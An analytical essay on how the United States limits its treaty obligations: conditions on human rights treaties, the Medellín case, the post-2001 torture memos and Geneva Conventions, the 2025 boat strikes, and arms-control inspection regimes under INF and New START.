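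The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* recounts how John Bricker, a Republican senator from Ohio, proposed a constitutional amendment in response to such worries. Its supporters warned of world government, and many feared that human rights treaties would force the South to end segregation. Bricker's 1953 version, which had 63 cosponsors, would have kept any treaty from changing domestic law until Congress passed a statute.

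President Eisenhower, also a Republican, thought the amendment would end American leadership abroad. He defeated it with help from Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader. Johnson arranged for a Democrat to propose the weaker version, which failed by one vote in 1954 after Johnson's aides found a missing senator to vote against it.

The Eisenhower administration made concessions to senators to defeat the Bricker Amendment. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles promised them that the United States would not join the human rights treaties that the UN was drafting. Attorney General Herbert Brownell assured them that they could approve such a treaty on the condition that it was non-self-executing, meaning that US courts could not enforce it without further legislation (Bradley and Goldsmith, 2000, *Treaties, Human Rights, and Conditional Consent*). For more than twenty years, presidents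 sent the Senate no major new human rights treaty. When President Carter submitted several in 1978, his lawyers had drafted conditions for them, including that they be non-self-executing. Such conditions let the Senate achieve, one treaty at a time, much of what Senator John Bricker had wanted to put in the Constitution.

### The conditions of 1992

The Senate approved the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in April 1992. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1992) had recommended approval with five reservations, five understandings, four declarations and a proviso. The United States' *Reservations and Declarations* limits what the country accepted in these ways:

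- Article 20 requires states to ban war propaganda and incitement to racial or religious hatred. The United States accepted no duty to restrict speech that its Constitution protects.
- Article 6 forbids death sentences for crimes committed by people under 18. The United States reserved the right to impose them under "existing or future laws".
- Article 7 forbids cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The United States accepted this only as far as its Constitution already forbids such treatment. In 1989 the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that a long wait on Virginia's death row would be inhuman.
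- Article 15 gives offenders the benefit of a lighter penalty if the law changes after their crime. The United States declined to adopt this rule.
- Articles 10 and 14 require separate treatment for young defendants and prisoners. The United States reserved the right to treat them as adults in exceptional circumstances.

The reservation on juvenile offenders had the gravest effect. Nevada sentenced Michael Domingues to death for two murders he committed at 16, and the US Supreme Court allowed such sentences at the time. Domingues argued that the covenant forbade the sentence and that the reservation was invalid. Nevada's supreme court rejected this in 1998, with two justices dissenting, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Between the covenant's ratification and 2003, American states executed 17 people for crimes they had committed as juveniles, which the covenant would have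 prohibited without the reservation.

The Supreme Court ended the execution of juvenile offenders in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy mentioned the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and noted that no other country still officially approved of the practice. But he based the decision on the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment, and said that world opinion supported this conclusion but did not control it. The United States has never withdrawn its reservation to the covenant's ban on these executions. If a later court overruled *Roper*, a U.S. state could resume them without breaching the covenant, although many lawyers would say that customary international law now forbids them.

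### Keeping claims out of court

The most far-reaching condition is a declaration that the covenant's first 27 articles, which contain all of its rights, are not self-executing. According to Bradley and Goldsmith, officials justified it by saying that American law already protected these rights and that judges would struggle with two sets of similar but differently worded guarantees. They also wanted the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties, to take part in any change to domestic law.

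The Supreme Court applied this declaration in the case of Humberto Álvarez Machaín, a Mexican doctor. In 1990 Mexicans working for the US Drug Enforcement Administration kidnapped him and flew him to Texas to stand trial over the murder of one of its agents. A judge acquitted him, and he sued one of the kidnappers for arbitrary arrest, which the covenant forbids. In 2004 the Court ruled that the covenant created no obligations that federal courts could enforce, because the United States had ratified it as non-self-executing. *Alvarez-Machain II* (2010), a law journal article, criticizes the justices for giving this point one sentence and no reasoning, although it might matter more than the rest of their decision.

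Americans also cannot bring such a claim to the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the covenant, because the United States has not joined the separate protocol that allows individual complaints. The United States did agree to let other governments complain about it to the committee, but no government used that procedure against any country in its first forty years.

Article IX of the Genocide Convention lets any member sue another at the World Court, but the United States reserved the right to consent to each case separately. This reservation ended Yugoslavia's attempt to sue the United States under the convention over the NATO bombing in 1999. A country that the United States sued could rely on the same exemption, as with the old American declaration at the World Court.

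But the Senate also told the president not to complete ratification until Congress had passed a law to carry out the convention. Congress did so in 1988, making genocide a federal crime. Ratification therefore changed American law, even though the United States had protected itself from being sued.

### Henkin against Bradley and Goldsmith

In *U.S. Ratification of Human Rights Conventions*, Henkin (1995) blamed these conditions on "the ghost of Senator Bricker". He charged that the United States was trying to make sure that joining a treaty never required it to change its laws, even where they fell below international standards. According to the Global Justice Center's *U.S. Aversion to International Human Rights Treaties*, Justice Department lawyers look for rights in a treaty that go beyond American law, and then draft a condition to limit each one.

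Eleven European governments objected to the American reservation on juvenile executions in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Most also objected to the reservation on cruel treatment, or insisted that it could not reduce American obligations. Finland and Sweden added that the American understanding on discrimination was in substance a reservation. Ten of the eleven said that the covenant would still apply between them and the United States, so their objections had little effect on the United States.

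The UN Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 24*, issued in November 1994, notes that 46 of the 127 members of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights had entered 150 reservations. The committee concluded that states may not reserve a right to execute children, and that they should not systematically reduce their obligations to what their own laws already require. It also said that an unacceptable reservation can normally be "severed", which would bind the United States to the whole covenant, including the provisions it had refused.

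In its *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)* (1995), the United States rejected severance on the ground that "obligation is based on consent". It argued that its entire ratification might be void if its reservations were invalid. It also denied that the committee could give binding interpretations of the covenant, since the governments that drafted the covenant had chosen not to grant that power.

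The law professor Ryan Goodman argues that severing a reservation can respect a state's consent better than ending its membership in the treaty, because many states would rather lose the reservation. This presumption is sensible when nobody knows what a government would have preferred. It is harder to apply to the United States, and the American legal position is stronger than the committee's here, because the United States had told the committee that its reservations were an essential part of its consent.

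Bradley and Goldsmith also defend the conditions as good policy. They estimate that the United States has ratified about 15% of its treaties since the founding subject to conditions that other parties had to accept. Presidents of both parties proposed the human rights conditions, usually before the Senate asked for them. In their view, conditions bring together senators who want to protect American sovereignty and those who want the country to take part in international institutions. Without conditions, the United States would have joined none of these treaties and would have had less standing to urge other governments to join.

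American officials argued that a government that takes its promises seriously will enter reservations to those it cannot keep. This argument has some merit, since many governments ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights without reservations and then jailed their critics. European governments also made reservations. Denmark, Norway and Sweden, for example, did not accept the covenant's ban on war propaganda.

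In 2011 the United States objected to Pakistan's reservations to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as incompatible with the treaty's "object and purpose". European states had made the same complaint about American reservations. Pakistan's reservations covered more rights and also rejected the duty to report to the Human Rights Committee, so the American objection was reasonable, but it relied on a test that the United States had resisted when others applied it to American reservations.

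Henkin noted that the conditions might still leave the United States with a real obligation. If it promises to protect a right to the level of its current law, it may break the treaty by later lowering that level. The juvenile reservation avoids even this obligation because it covers future laws, but the United States accepted most of the covenant's provisions without any reservation. Ratification therefore does change what the country must do, chiefly if American law later weakens its protections, though nobody could enforce that obligation in an American court without a new statute.

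### Women, children and disability

Conditions have mostly failed to help later treaties through the Senate, which casts doubt on the idea that they reassure reluctant senators. President Carter signed the convention on discrimination against women in 1980. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it with conditions in 1994 and again in 2002, but the full Senate never voted. The Clinton administration signed the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1995, and no president has sent it to the Senate. Since Somalia ratified it in 2015, the United States has been the only UN member that is not a party to it.

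On December 4, 2012, the Senate rejected the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, even though the Obama administration had proposed the usual conditions, including non-self-execution, and said that no American law would have to change. The convention's drafters had drawn on American law, above all the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Bob Dole, a former Republican leader of the Senate and a disabled veteran, came to the chamber in a wheelchair to support it. The vote was 61 to 38 in favor, five votes short of the required two-thirds, and all 38 opponents were Republicans. Some of them warned that UN officials might interfere with parents who taught disabled children at home, although the treaty's committee could only make recommendations, which American courts could not have enforced.

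A Heritage Foundation paper by Rabkin (2020) helps explain why conditions did not satisfy these opponents. He writes that the American founders would have rejected guaranteeing rights by treaty, because they expected citizens to answer abuses by replacing their government. Someone who believes this has no reason to support a human rights treaty just because its conditions make it harmless. The compromise Bradley and Goldsmith describe won Senate approval for four treaties between 1986 and 1994, but the Senate has approved no major human rights treaty since.

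Two agreements that imposed only narrow duties changed what American officials did. In 2002, with the Senate's consent, the United States ratified protocols to the Convention on the Rights of the Child on child soldiers and on the sale of children, without joining the convention itself. The armed services then wrote rules to keep 17-year-old recruits out of direct combat.

### Medellín's case

José Medellín's case shows what can happen when the United States joins a treaty without reservations. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires police to tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate. The United States ratified it in 1969, along with the protocol it later used to sue Iran at the World Court.

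In June 1993, Medellín, an 18-year-old Mexican citizen who had lived in the United States since childhood, took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston. He confessed after the police read him the usual warnings, but they did not tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest. A Texas court sentenced him to death. Mexican officials learned of his case in 1997, when he wrote to them from death row. His lawyers later complained about the missing notice, but Texas courts held that it was too late because he had not raised the issue at trial.

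Mexico sued the United States under the same protocol in January 2003, over Medellín and dozens of other prisoners. In the *Avena* judgment of March 2004, the World Court found that American authorities had failed to inform 51 of the prisoners of their rights. It required the United States to review each conviction and sentence, by a method of its own choosing, to see whether the breach had harmed the defendant's case, but did not order the prisoners' release.

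Oklahoma's governor responded quickly, commuting the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, one of the prisoners, in May 2004 and citing the World Court's ruling. Texas refused to reopen its cases. In February 2005, President Bush, a former governor of Texas, issued his memorandum telling state courts to carry out the judgment. A week later his administration withdrew from the protocol, which would prevent another such ruling.

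In March 2008 the Supreme Court ruled against Medellín, six to three. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with World Court decisions. Chief Justice John Roberts read this as a promise that Congress and the president would act. He held that it did not make the judgment law in American courts, and that Bush's memorandum could not do so either. He noted that the Charter's remedy for disobedience is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

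Congress could still have done so, but a bill introduced in the House in July 2008 did not pass. The World Court ordered the United States to prevent Medellín's execution while the court considered a new request from Mexico. Texas executed him on August 5, after the Supreme Court refused a delay by five votes to four. In January 2009 the World Court unanimously found that the United States had broken its order. Texas executed five more of the prisoners named in *Avena* between 2011 and 2018.

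Bush wanted to comply, so his own unwillingness to be judged cannot explain why the United States did not. Moravcsik's account of divided American institutions fits better, because Texas and Congress could each block compliance by doing nothing. The US withdrawal from the protocol fits Krisch's expectation that a dominant state will leave an arrangement that constrains it.

The duty to notify consulates survived, however, and officials began to take it more seriously. Since December 2014, federal court rules have required judges to tell defendants at their first appearance that foreigners may have their consulate notified. Koh's theory predicts this kind of routine compliance. But the rule came too late for Medellín, and it covers only the original duty, which a foreign court can no longer enforce.

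### Refusing review by other governments

The United States also sends reports on the covenant to the Human Rights Committee, as ratification requires. Committee members most recently questioned American officials in October 2023.

The UN's Universal Periodic Review is a separate process that covers every member state, regardless of which treaties it has joined. About every four and a half years, each government presents its human rights record in Geneva, answers other governments' questions and receives their recommendations, which it may reject. The United States took part in 2010, 2015 and 2020. The first Trump administration sent a delegation in 2020 even though it had left the Human Rights Council, which runs the review, in 2018.

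The second Trump administration did not attend the UN's periodic review of the United States' human rights record on November 7, 2025. Human Rights Watch's *US Skips UN Periodic Rights Review* (2025) notes that no country had gone unreviewed since the UN created the process in 2006. Israel missed its session in January 2013 but took part later that year, according to The Insider's *США стали первым государством, полностью отказавшимся от проверки в ООН* (2026). The UN Human Rights Council rescheduled the US review for November 10, 2026, but no American delegation attended.

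The Associated Press' *The US to Become First Nation to Fully Shun* (2026) reports the State Department's statement that it gave the council "no credibility" because the council failed to condemn the worst abusers. Many democracies share some of that criticism, since the council's members have often included repressive governments. But the usual objections based on sovereignty do not apply to a review that produces only advice. The administration was refusing to answer questions about its conduct, though earlier administrations had answered such questions without accepting any new obligation.

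The council again chose persuasion. It expressed regret and moved the review to its session of January 18–29, 2027, according to RTTNews' *US Declines To Take Part In UN Human Rights Review* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) warns that other governments will treat the process as optional if refusing it has no consequences. The organization wants the UN's human rights chief to report on the United States in March 2027, with or without American cooperation.

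## Torture and the Geneva Conventions after 2001

The United States limited its obligations under human rights treaties by attaching conditions when it joined them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration's lawyers reinterpreted treaties that already bound the country, without withdrawing from them. These were the UN Convention Against Torture, which the United States had ratified in 1994, and the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect people captured in war. The administration wanted to use harsh methods on al Qaeda prisoners, including waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning.

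### From "severe pain" to organ failure

Article 1 of the Torture Convention defines torture as intentionally inflicting "severe pain or suffering, whether physical or mental" for purposes such as obtaining information, when a public official is involved. The Reagan administration proposed an understanding that limited torture to "excruciating and agonizing" pain. Critics complained that this narrowed the treaty's definition, so the first Bush administration went back to the word "severe". But its version required the torturer to "specifically" intend the pain, and it counted mental suffering only if it involved "prolonged mental harm" from one of four listed causes, such as a threat of imminent death. Congress copied this wording into a 1994 law that made torture abroad a crime.

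In a case of mock execution, for example, a court applying the treaty would ask how badly the prisoner suffered, but the American wording would also require it to ask whether the harm lasted. The UN Committee Against Torture, which monitors the convention, later complained that nobody can measure "prolonged mental harm" objectively.

In August 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding, narrowed the definition of torture again in a memorandum titled *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A*. John Yoo, the sovereigntist law professor, was working at the office and drafted most of the memorandum. Jay Bybee, who headed the office, signed it. The table compares the memorandum with the treaty and the American law.

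| Issue | Torture Convention | American understanding and statute | August 2002 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical pain | "Severe" | "Severe" | As intense as the pain of organ failure, impaired bodily function or death |
| Mental pain | "Severe" | "Prolonged mental harm" from a listed cause | Harm that lasts, for example, months or years |
| Intent | "Intentionally inflicted" | "Specifically intended" | Severe pain must be the interrogator's precise objective |
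| Emergencies | "No exceptional circumstances whatsoever" justify torture | No provision | Necessity or self-defense may excuse it |

To define "severe pain," the lawyers turned to statutes on health benefits. Those laws list severe pain among the symptoms of a medical emergency, in which an untreated patient may suffer serious damage to an organ or bodily function. The lawyers concluded that pain is severe only if it reaches the level that accompanies such damage. But the statutes list pain as a warning sign of injury and do not define its severity by the injury. Pain can be severe without threatening an organ, as when a dentist drills into a nerve without anesthetic.

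The lawyers wrote that an interrogator who merely knew a method would cause severe pain lacked the intent required for torture. He could claim that he only wanted information, although the treaty lists obtaining information as a typical purpose of torture. The lawyers conceded that a jury would probably infer intent from his knowledge. They also admitted in a footnote that if the treaty requires only ordinary intent, the American understanding modifies the obligation. In that case, the understanding would in effect be a reservation.

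The Justice Department's August 2002 interrogation memo cited an Israeli Supreme Court decision that allowed interrogators to plead necessity. According to the memo, the Israeli judges could not have considered the methods torture, because the Convention Against Torture rules out that defense for torture. Ten pages later, the memo concluded that Americans accused of torture could plead necessity, because Congress had left the convention's ban on such excuses out of the US torture statute. It added that Congress could not regulate wartime interrogations that the president ordered, although the Constitution gives Congress power to make rules about captures.

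These last arguments made it less likely that an American prosecutor would enforce the United States' obligations to other countries, but they did not change those obligations. On the same day, the Office of Legal Counsel sent the CIA a second opinion, *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), which approved waterboarding and other methods for interrogating a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah.

### A war outside the Geneva Conventions

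President Bush decided on February 7, 2002, that the Geneva Conventions did not protect al Qaeda prisoners. His decision depended on two articles that all four conventions share. Article 2, quoted in Open Casebook's *Human Rights Goes to War*, applies the conventions to armed conflict "between two or more of the High Contracting Parties", meaning member states, and al Qaeda was not a state. Article 3, usually called Common Article 3, sets minimum standards for conflicts "not of an international character" on a member's territory, including bans on torture, cruel treatment and "outrages upon personal dignity". Bush determined that it did not apply because the war crossed borders and was therefore international.

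On this reading, Article 3 did not cover the war with al-Qaeda because the war was international, and Article 2 did not cover it because al-Qaeda was not a state, so prisoners from that war had no treaty protection. Bush accepted that the conventions covered the war with the Taliban, since Afghanistan had joined them, but he denied Taliban fighters both prisoner-of-war status and the protection of Article 3. He ordered the armed forces to treat prisoners humanely as a matter of policy, and the order did not mention the CIA.

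Secretary of State Colin Powell had warned that refusing to apply the conventions would reverse more than a century of American practice and endanger captured Americans. In a draft memorandum, White House counsel Alberto Gonzales wrote that one advantage of refusing was a lower risk that officials would be prosecuted under the War Crimes Act of 1996, which made violations of Common Article 3 a federal crime.

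The U.S. Supreme Court rejected Bush's reading in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006). Afghan militia forces had captured Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver, in 2001 and handed him to the Americans, who planned to try him for conspiracy before a military commission at Guantánamo Bay. Five of the eight justices taking part held that "not of an international character" means "not between nations", so Article 3 covers the conflicts that Article 2 leaves out. Article 3 requires trial by a "regularly constituted court", and the commission did not qualify as one.

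The majority's reading in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* fits the two articles together, while Bush's leaves a gap in a provision meant as a minimum. The government still had a reasonable historical point, because the diplomats of 1949 were thinking mainly of civil wars. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought the Court owed the president deference and asked where the majority found "the authority – or the audacity" to contradict him.

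Congress had allowed military commissions only if they followed the law of war, which includes Common Article 3. The government lost under that statute, so the justices did not have to decide whether a prisoner can enforce the Geneva Conventions directly. As in *Medellín* two years later, the treaty's effect in an American court depended on what Congress had enacted.

### Cruel treatment outside the United States

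Article 16 of the Torture Convention also requires states to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture. A U.S. Senate reservation limited this duty to what the Fifth, Eighth and Fourteenth Amendments forbade, and a later reservation did the same for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In January 2005, during his confirmation as attorney general, Gonzales gave the Article 16 reservation a new reading, arguing that because these amendments do not protect foreigners held abroad, Article 16 did not protect them from American interrogators either.

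Abraham Sofaer, who had presented the treaty to the Senate in 1990 as the State Department's legal adviser, disagreed. He wrote that the reservation was meant to settle which acts counted as cruel, not to let Americans do abroad what they could not do at home. His account is persuasive because officials in 1990 had complained about the vagueness of "degrading", not about where the ban applied. The administration had a better argument in Article 16, which covers "any territory under its jurisdiction", a phrase that may not include a secret prison in another country.

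Finland objected to this reservation in 1996, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection, saying that its general reference to national law left other members unsure what the United States had accepted. In 2005, American officials were arguing about the same question.

In December 2005 Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act, which bans cruel treatment of anyone in American custody, whatever their nationality and wherever they are. Senator John McCain, whom the North Vietnamese had tortured as a prisoner of war, wrote the main provision, and the Senate backed it by 90 votes to 9. Bush signed the act but said he would interpret it consistently with his powers as commander in chief.

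### The officials' defense

Officials who approved the program say they were trying to obey the law and prevent another attack. The CIA asked for legal advice before it waterboarded anyone. Yoo has argued that his job was to find the legal limit, and that policymakers had to decide how close to get to it. No prosecutor had ever used the torture statute, so no court had explained its terms.

The UN Convention Against Torture gives some support to a high threshold for torture. It requires states to make torture a crime but does not require this for cruel treatment, so its drafters evidently regarded torture as worse. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that five methods Britain had used on prisoners in Northern Ireland, including hooding and sleep deprivation, were inhuman and degrading but not torture. That precedent also supports a high threshold, but Britain still lost the case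 because European law forbids inhuman and degrading treatment as well as torture.

U.S. officials argued that terrorists who attack civilians and wear no uniform should not enjoy the privileges of soldiers. This is a strong argument against prisoner-of-war status, but Common Article 3 does not grant that status. It forbids only treatment that its drafters thought nobody should suffer.

Bush and former CIA directors also say that the interrogations produced information that stopped attacks. The Senate Intelligence Committee disputed this in a report released in December 2014, which concluded that the CIA's harsh methods did not work. The committee's Republican members and the CIA rejected that conclusion. The report also found that the CIA had held at least 119 people, used the methods on at least 39 of them, and misled the Justice Department about the program. For example, the 2002 opinion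 on Abu Zubaydah assumed that he was among al Qaeda's highest-ranking members, but the CIA later concluded that he had not belonged to the organization. Whether or not the methods worked, lawyers provide a weak check when they rely on facts supplied by the agency seeking permission.

### How the program ended

The August 2002 memorandum leaked to the press in June 2004. Jack Goldsmith, the other prominent sovereigntist, was by then running the Office of Legal Counsel and withdrew it. In December his successor, Daniel Levin, issued a replacement, *Legal Standards Applicable Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2004). Levin rejected the comparison with organ failure and dropped the sections on presidential power and possible defenses as "unnecessary", without saying whether they were wrong.

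In December 2004, Daniel Levin of the Office of Legal Counsel issued a new legal definition of torture, with a footnote saying that none of the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of prisoners would change. The office's *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (May 2005) tested specific CIA methods against the new definition. Although the reasoning was better, the office still approved the methods, including waterboarding.

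*Hamdan* had more effect because it exposed interrogators to prosecution under the War Crimes Act. In September 2006 Bush said the ruling had put the future of the CIA program in question, and he moved 14 prisoners from secret sites to Guantánamo. He then asked Congress for help, and in October he signed the Military Commissions Act. The act restored the commissions and replaced the general crime of violating Common Article 3 with a list of serious offenses, a change Congress backdated to 1997. It also barred people from invoking the Geneva Conventions as a source of rights in lawsuits against the United States or its officials.

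Even McCain's ban left room for interpretation. In July 2007 the Justice Department found six interrogation methods legal under it, including keeping a prisoner awake for up to 96 hours. The CIA last used such methods that November. On January 22, 2009, two days after taking office, President Obama ordered every agency to follow Common Article 3 and the Army's interrogation manual, told the CIA to close its prisons, and forbade officials to rely on the Bush-era legal opinions. A later president could have canceled this order, but in 2015 Congress passed a law limiting interrogators to the methods in the Army manual.

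This partly fits Koh's account, since government lawyers, judges and legislators moved policy back toward compliance with the treaties. But the process took years and began only after a leak. No international body could force the change. The United States had opted out of the clause that lets members take disputes to the World Court when it ratified the Torture Convention.

### Why nobody stood trial

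The Torture Convention requires member states to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers found on their territory, and it does not allow a superior's orders as a justification. In 2009, Attorney General Eric Holder announced that the Obama administration would not prosecute interrogators who had followed legal advice. A prosecutor, John Durham, reviewed the treatment of 101 prisoners, investigated two deaths in custody, and closed both cases in 2012 without charges.

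The case for protecting a junior interrogator whose government told him a method was lawful is fair, but it does not cover the people who gave or requested the advice. The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates the department's own lawyers, found that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional misconduct. In January 2010 David Margolis, a senior official, downgraded the finding to poor judgment. By then Bybee was a federal appeals judge and Yoo had returned to Berkeley.

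Foreign courts did slightly more. In 2011, a Spanish judge suspended a criminal case against people who had written the legal opinions and deferred to the United States, according to dwkcommentaries' *Spain’s Criminal Case Against U.S. Authors of Legal Memoranda Allegedly Justifying Torture*. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Poland in 2014, and against Romania and Lithuania in 2018, for hosting CIA prisons. Because these countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction, they paid compensation for a program that the United States had run.

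### Does citing the law change minds?

Public opinion could also restrain a government that reinterprets a treaty, if voters care about international law. Wallace (2013), in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, tested this with experiments in two national surveys of Americans, varying what respondents learned about international law. Those who learned of a legal commitment were less willing to support torture, and the effect was strongest when the pressure to use torture was greatest.

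In Wallace's experiment, whether the agreement was formally binding made little difference. Respondents reacted more to how precise the rules were and whether outsiders enforced them, and their political ideology also mattered. These results help explain why the Torture Convention at first did little to restrain American policy, since the word "severe" is imprecise and the United States had refused most outside enforcement. The experiment also tested the law under more favorable conditions than real politics would offer, because in 2004 Americans who heard that a treaty banned torture also heard their president say that the United States did not torture.

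### The legal case for the boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, American forces began destroying boats in the Caribbean that officials said were carrying drugs. By mid-November they had carried out 20 known attacks there and in the Pacific, killing at least 80 people, according to The Intercept (2025). The Office of Legal Counsel approved the strikes in a written opinion. WOLA, a human rights group that works on Latin America, dates the opinion to September 5 and says it is still secret. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the president had determined that their smugglers were "unlawful combatants". In October, KION, a California television station, reported that lawmakers had repeatedly asked for the opinion behind this notice and had not received it.

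In 2002, Bush's lawyers said that the Geneva Conventions did not protect al Qaeda prisoners. Trump's lawyers have in one respect reversed that argument. They say that the law of armed conflict applies, because in war a government may kill enemy fighters without trying to arrest them. Outside war, it may normally kill a suspect only to stop an immediate threat to life.

The method is otherwise similar, in that a presidential finding again determines which body of law applies. *Memo Blessing Boat Strikes Relies on Trump’s Claims* (Goddard, 2025) quotes the New York Times's finding that the claim of armed conflict derived heavily from the White House's own assertions. The conflict again has to fit two opposite descriptions. It is serious enough to permit killing, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* reports that the lawyers place it below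 the level of "war" that would require congressional approval.

Supporters of the strikes argue that traffickers knowingly sell a deadly product, and some compare cocaine and fentanyl to chemical weapons. Drugs do kill many Americans, but smuggling them is a crime, not an armed attack, and the Coast Guard has long handled it by stopping boats and arresting crews. Just Security concludes that the strikes would be unlawful even if the law of armed conflict applied.

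The closest parallel to the torture memorandum appears in a separate opinion on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which the Justice Department released in redacted form in January 2026. It describes civilians who assist in "war-sustaining activities" as taking a direct part in hostilities, which would make them lawful targets. Just Security points out that the opinion cites no authority for this. Common Article 3 protects people who take "no active part" in the fighting. If raising money for an armed group counts as fighting, that protection would cover fewer people, much as the 2002 memorandum narrowed the meaning of "severe pain".

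*Hamdan* makes the administration's position harder to sustain, because if the United States is in an armed conflict with cartels, Common Article 3 applies and forbids killing people who are no longer taking part in the fighting. In the first attack, American forces struck a second time and killed two survivors in the wreckage. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* argues that no reading of the law of war permits this.

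The opinion also reportedly concludes that the personnel involved would not face prosecution. The opinion cannot bind a court, and a later administration could withdraw it. WOLA argues that the strikes are murder under American law. But Holder's 2009 decision gives anyone who relied on the opinion good reason to expect that no prosecutor will bring charges.

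## Arms control and trade rules the United States accepted

Arms control and trade agreements are the strongest evidence that the United States accepts some outside limits. It let Soviet and later Russian inspectors watch the gates of a rocket plant in Utah, and it let Russian officers count the warheads on its missiles, although it kept outside monitors away from its secret prisons for years. It also repealed tax breaks and labeling laws after losing trade cases.

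### Watching a factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Soviet SS-20 missiles threatened Western Europe, and American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory, so each country gained from the other's disarmament. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty [INF Treaty]*.

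Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, falling to 10 in the last five years. The inspections covered bases and depots but not missile factories. This was a problem at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had built the banned SS-20 and wanted to keep assembling the SS-25, which was permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages and traveled in similar canisters and rail cars, so an SS-20 could have left the plant disguised as an SS-25.

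*INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history of these inspections, describes how the negotiators solved this. Up to 30 Americans could live beside the Votkinsk plant and watch its gates day and night, but they could not go inside. They weighed and measured any rail car big enough to hold an SS-20, and the treaty let them scan the missile through its canister. A scan could distinguish the three-stage SS-25 from the SS-20, which had two stages and a shorter second stage. Eight times a year, the Americans could also have a canister opened to look inside.

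The United States assembled no missile that resembled a banned one, but for reciprocity it gave the Soviet Union the same right to monitor a plant continuously. Soviet inspectors moved to Magna, Utah, where a Hercules company plant had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. They patrolled the two-mile fence and measured large vehicles as they left. *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* notes that no other American defense plant ever came under continuous Soviet inspection. Monitoring at the Magna plant and its Soviet counterpart ended on May 31, 2001, when the INF Treaty's inspection rights expired, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the Pentagon agency that ran the American side.

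Early in 1987, American negotiators had asked for more, including the right to inspect any suspicious site. They dropped this demand in August, after Moscow had shown that it might agree. One reason was that Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American defense plants and intelligence facilities. Because inspection rights were reciprocal, the United States admitted Soviet inspectors to Utah, but both sides also limited what they were willing to open.

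### One inspection under New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The Senate held more than 20 hearings before approving the treaty by 71 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). President Obama had won over some Republicans by promising about $85 billion over ten years for the American nuclear weapons complex.

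Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year. According to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), ten of these could be at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites, such as depots, that held only non-deployed ones. *New START ABA*, the American government's article-by-article analysis, sets out the procedure. A Russian inspection of an American missile base would go like this:

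1. Russia gives at least 32 hours' notice that a team of up to ten inspectors will land at one of two agreed airports. It does not yet name the base.
2. American escorts check the team's equipment. Within four hours of landing, the team leader names the base in writing.
3. Within another hour, the base must stop moving missiles, opening silo doors and working on warheads. The Americans have 24 hours to bring the team there.
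4. At the base, the escorts hand over a written statement of how many warheads each deployed missile carries.
5. The team leader chooses one missile.
6. The Americans may cover each warhead to hide its design. The inspectors can examine the covers first, and the covers must not stop them from counting.
7. The inspectors count the warheads, compare the number with the one on the list, and record the result in a report.

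Cheating is risky because the Americans must declare how many warheads each missile carries before they know which missile the Russians will choose to inspect. If a tenth of the missiles carried more warheads than declared, one random inspection would have a 10% chance of exposing the cheating, and ten would have about a 65% chance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that New START had fewer inspections than the 28 a year under START I, the 1991 treaty it replaced, but that each inspection covered more.

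The inspectors learned little beyond the count. Only the host country could take photographs, and the inspectors could speak to base staff only through their escorts. The two countries took disputes about compliance to a joint commission, where neither could outvote the other. The INF Treaty had a similar commission.

### How New START ended

The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START by February 2023, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). They agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt, complaining that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors away.

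The treaty did allow temporary exemptions. According to the American analysis, negotiators wanted to keep inspectors away from facilities involved in unrelated military operations, such as an air base supporting a war, and agreed that exemptions should be infrequent. The United States replied that the clause covered particular facilities with particular problems, not a country's whole arsenal. This is clearly the better reading, but the dispute shows how a rival can stretch an exemption that also served American interests.

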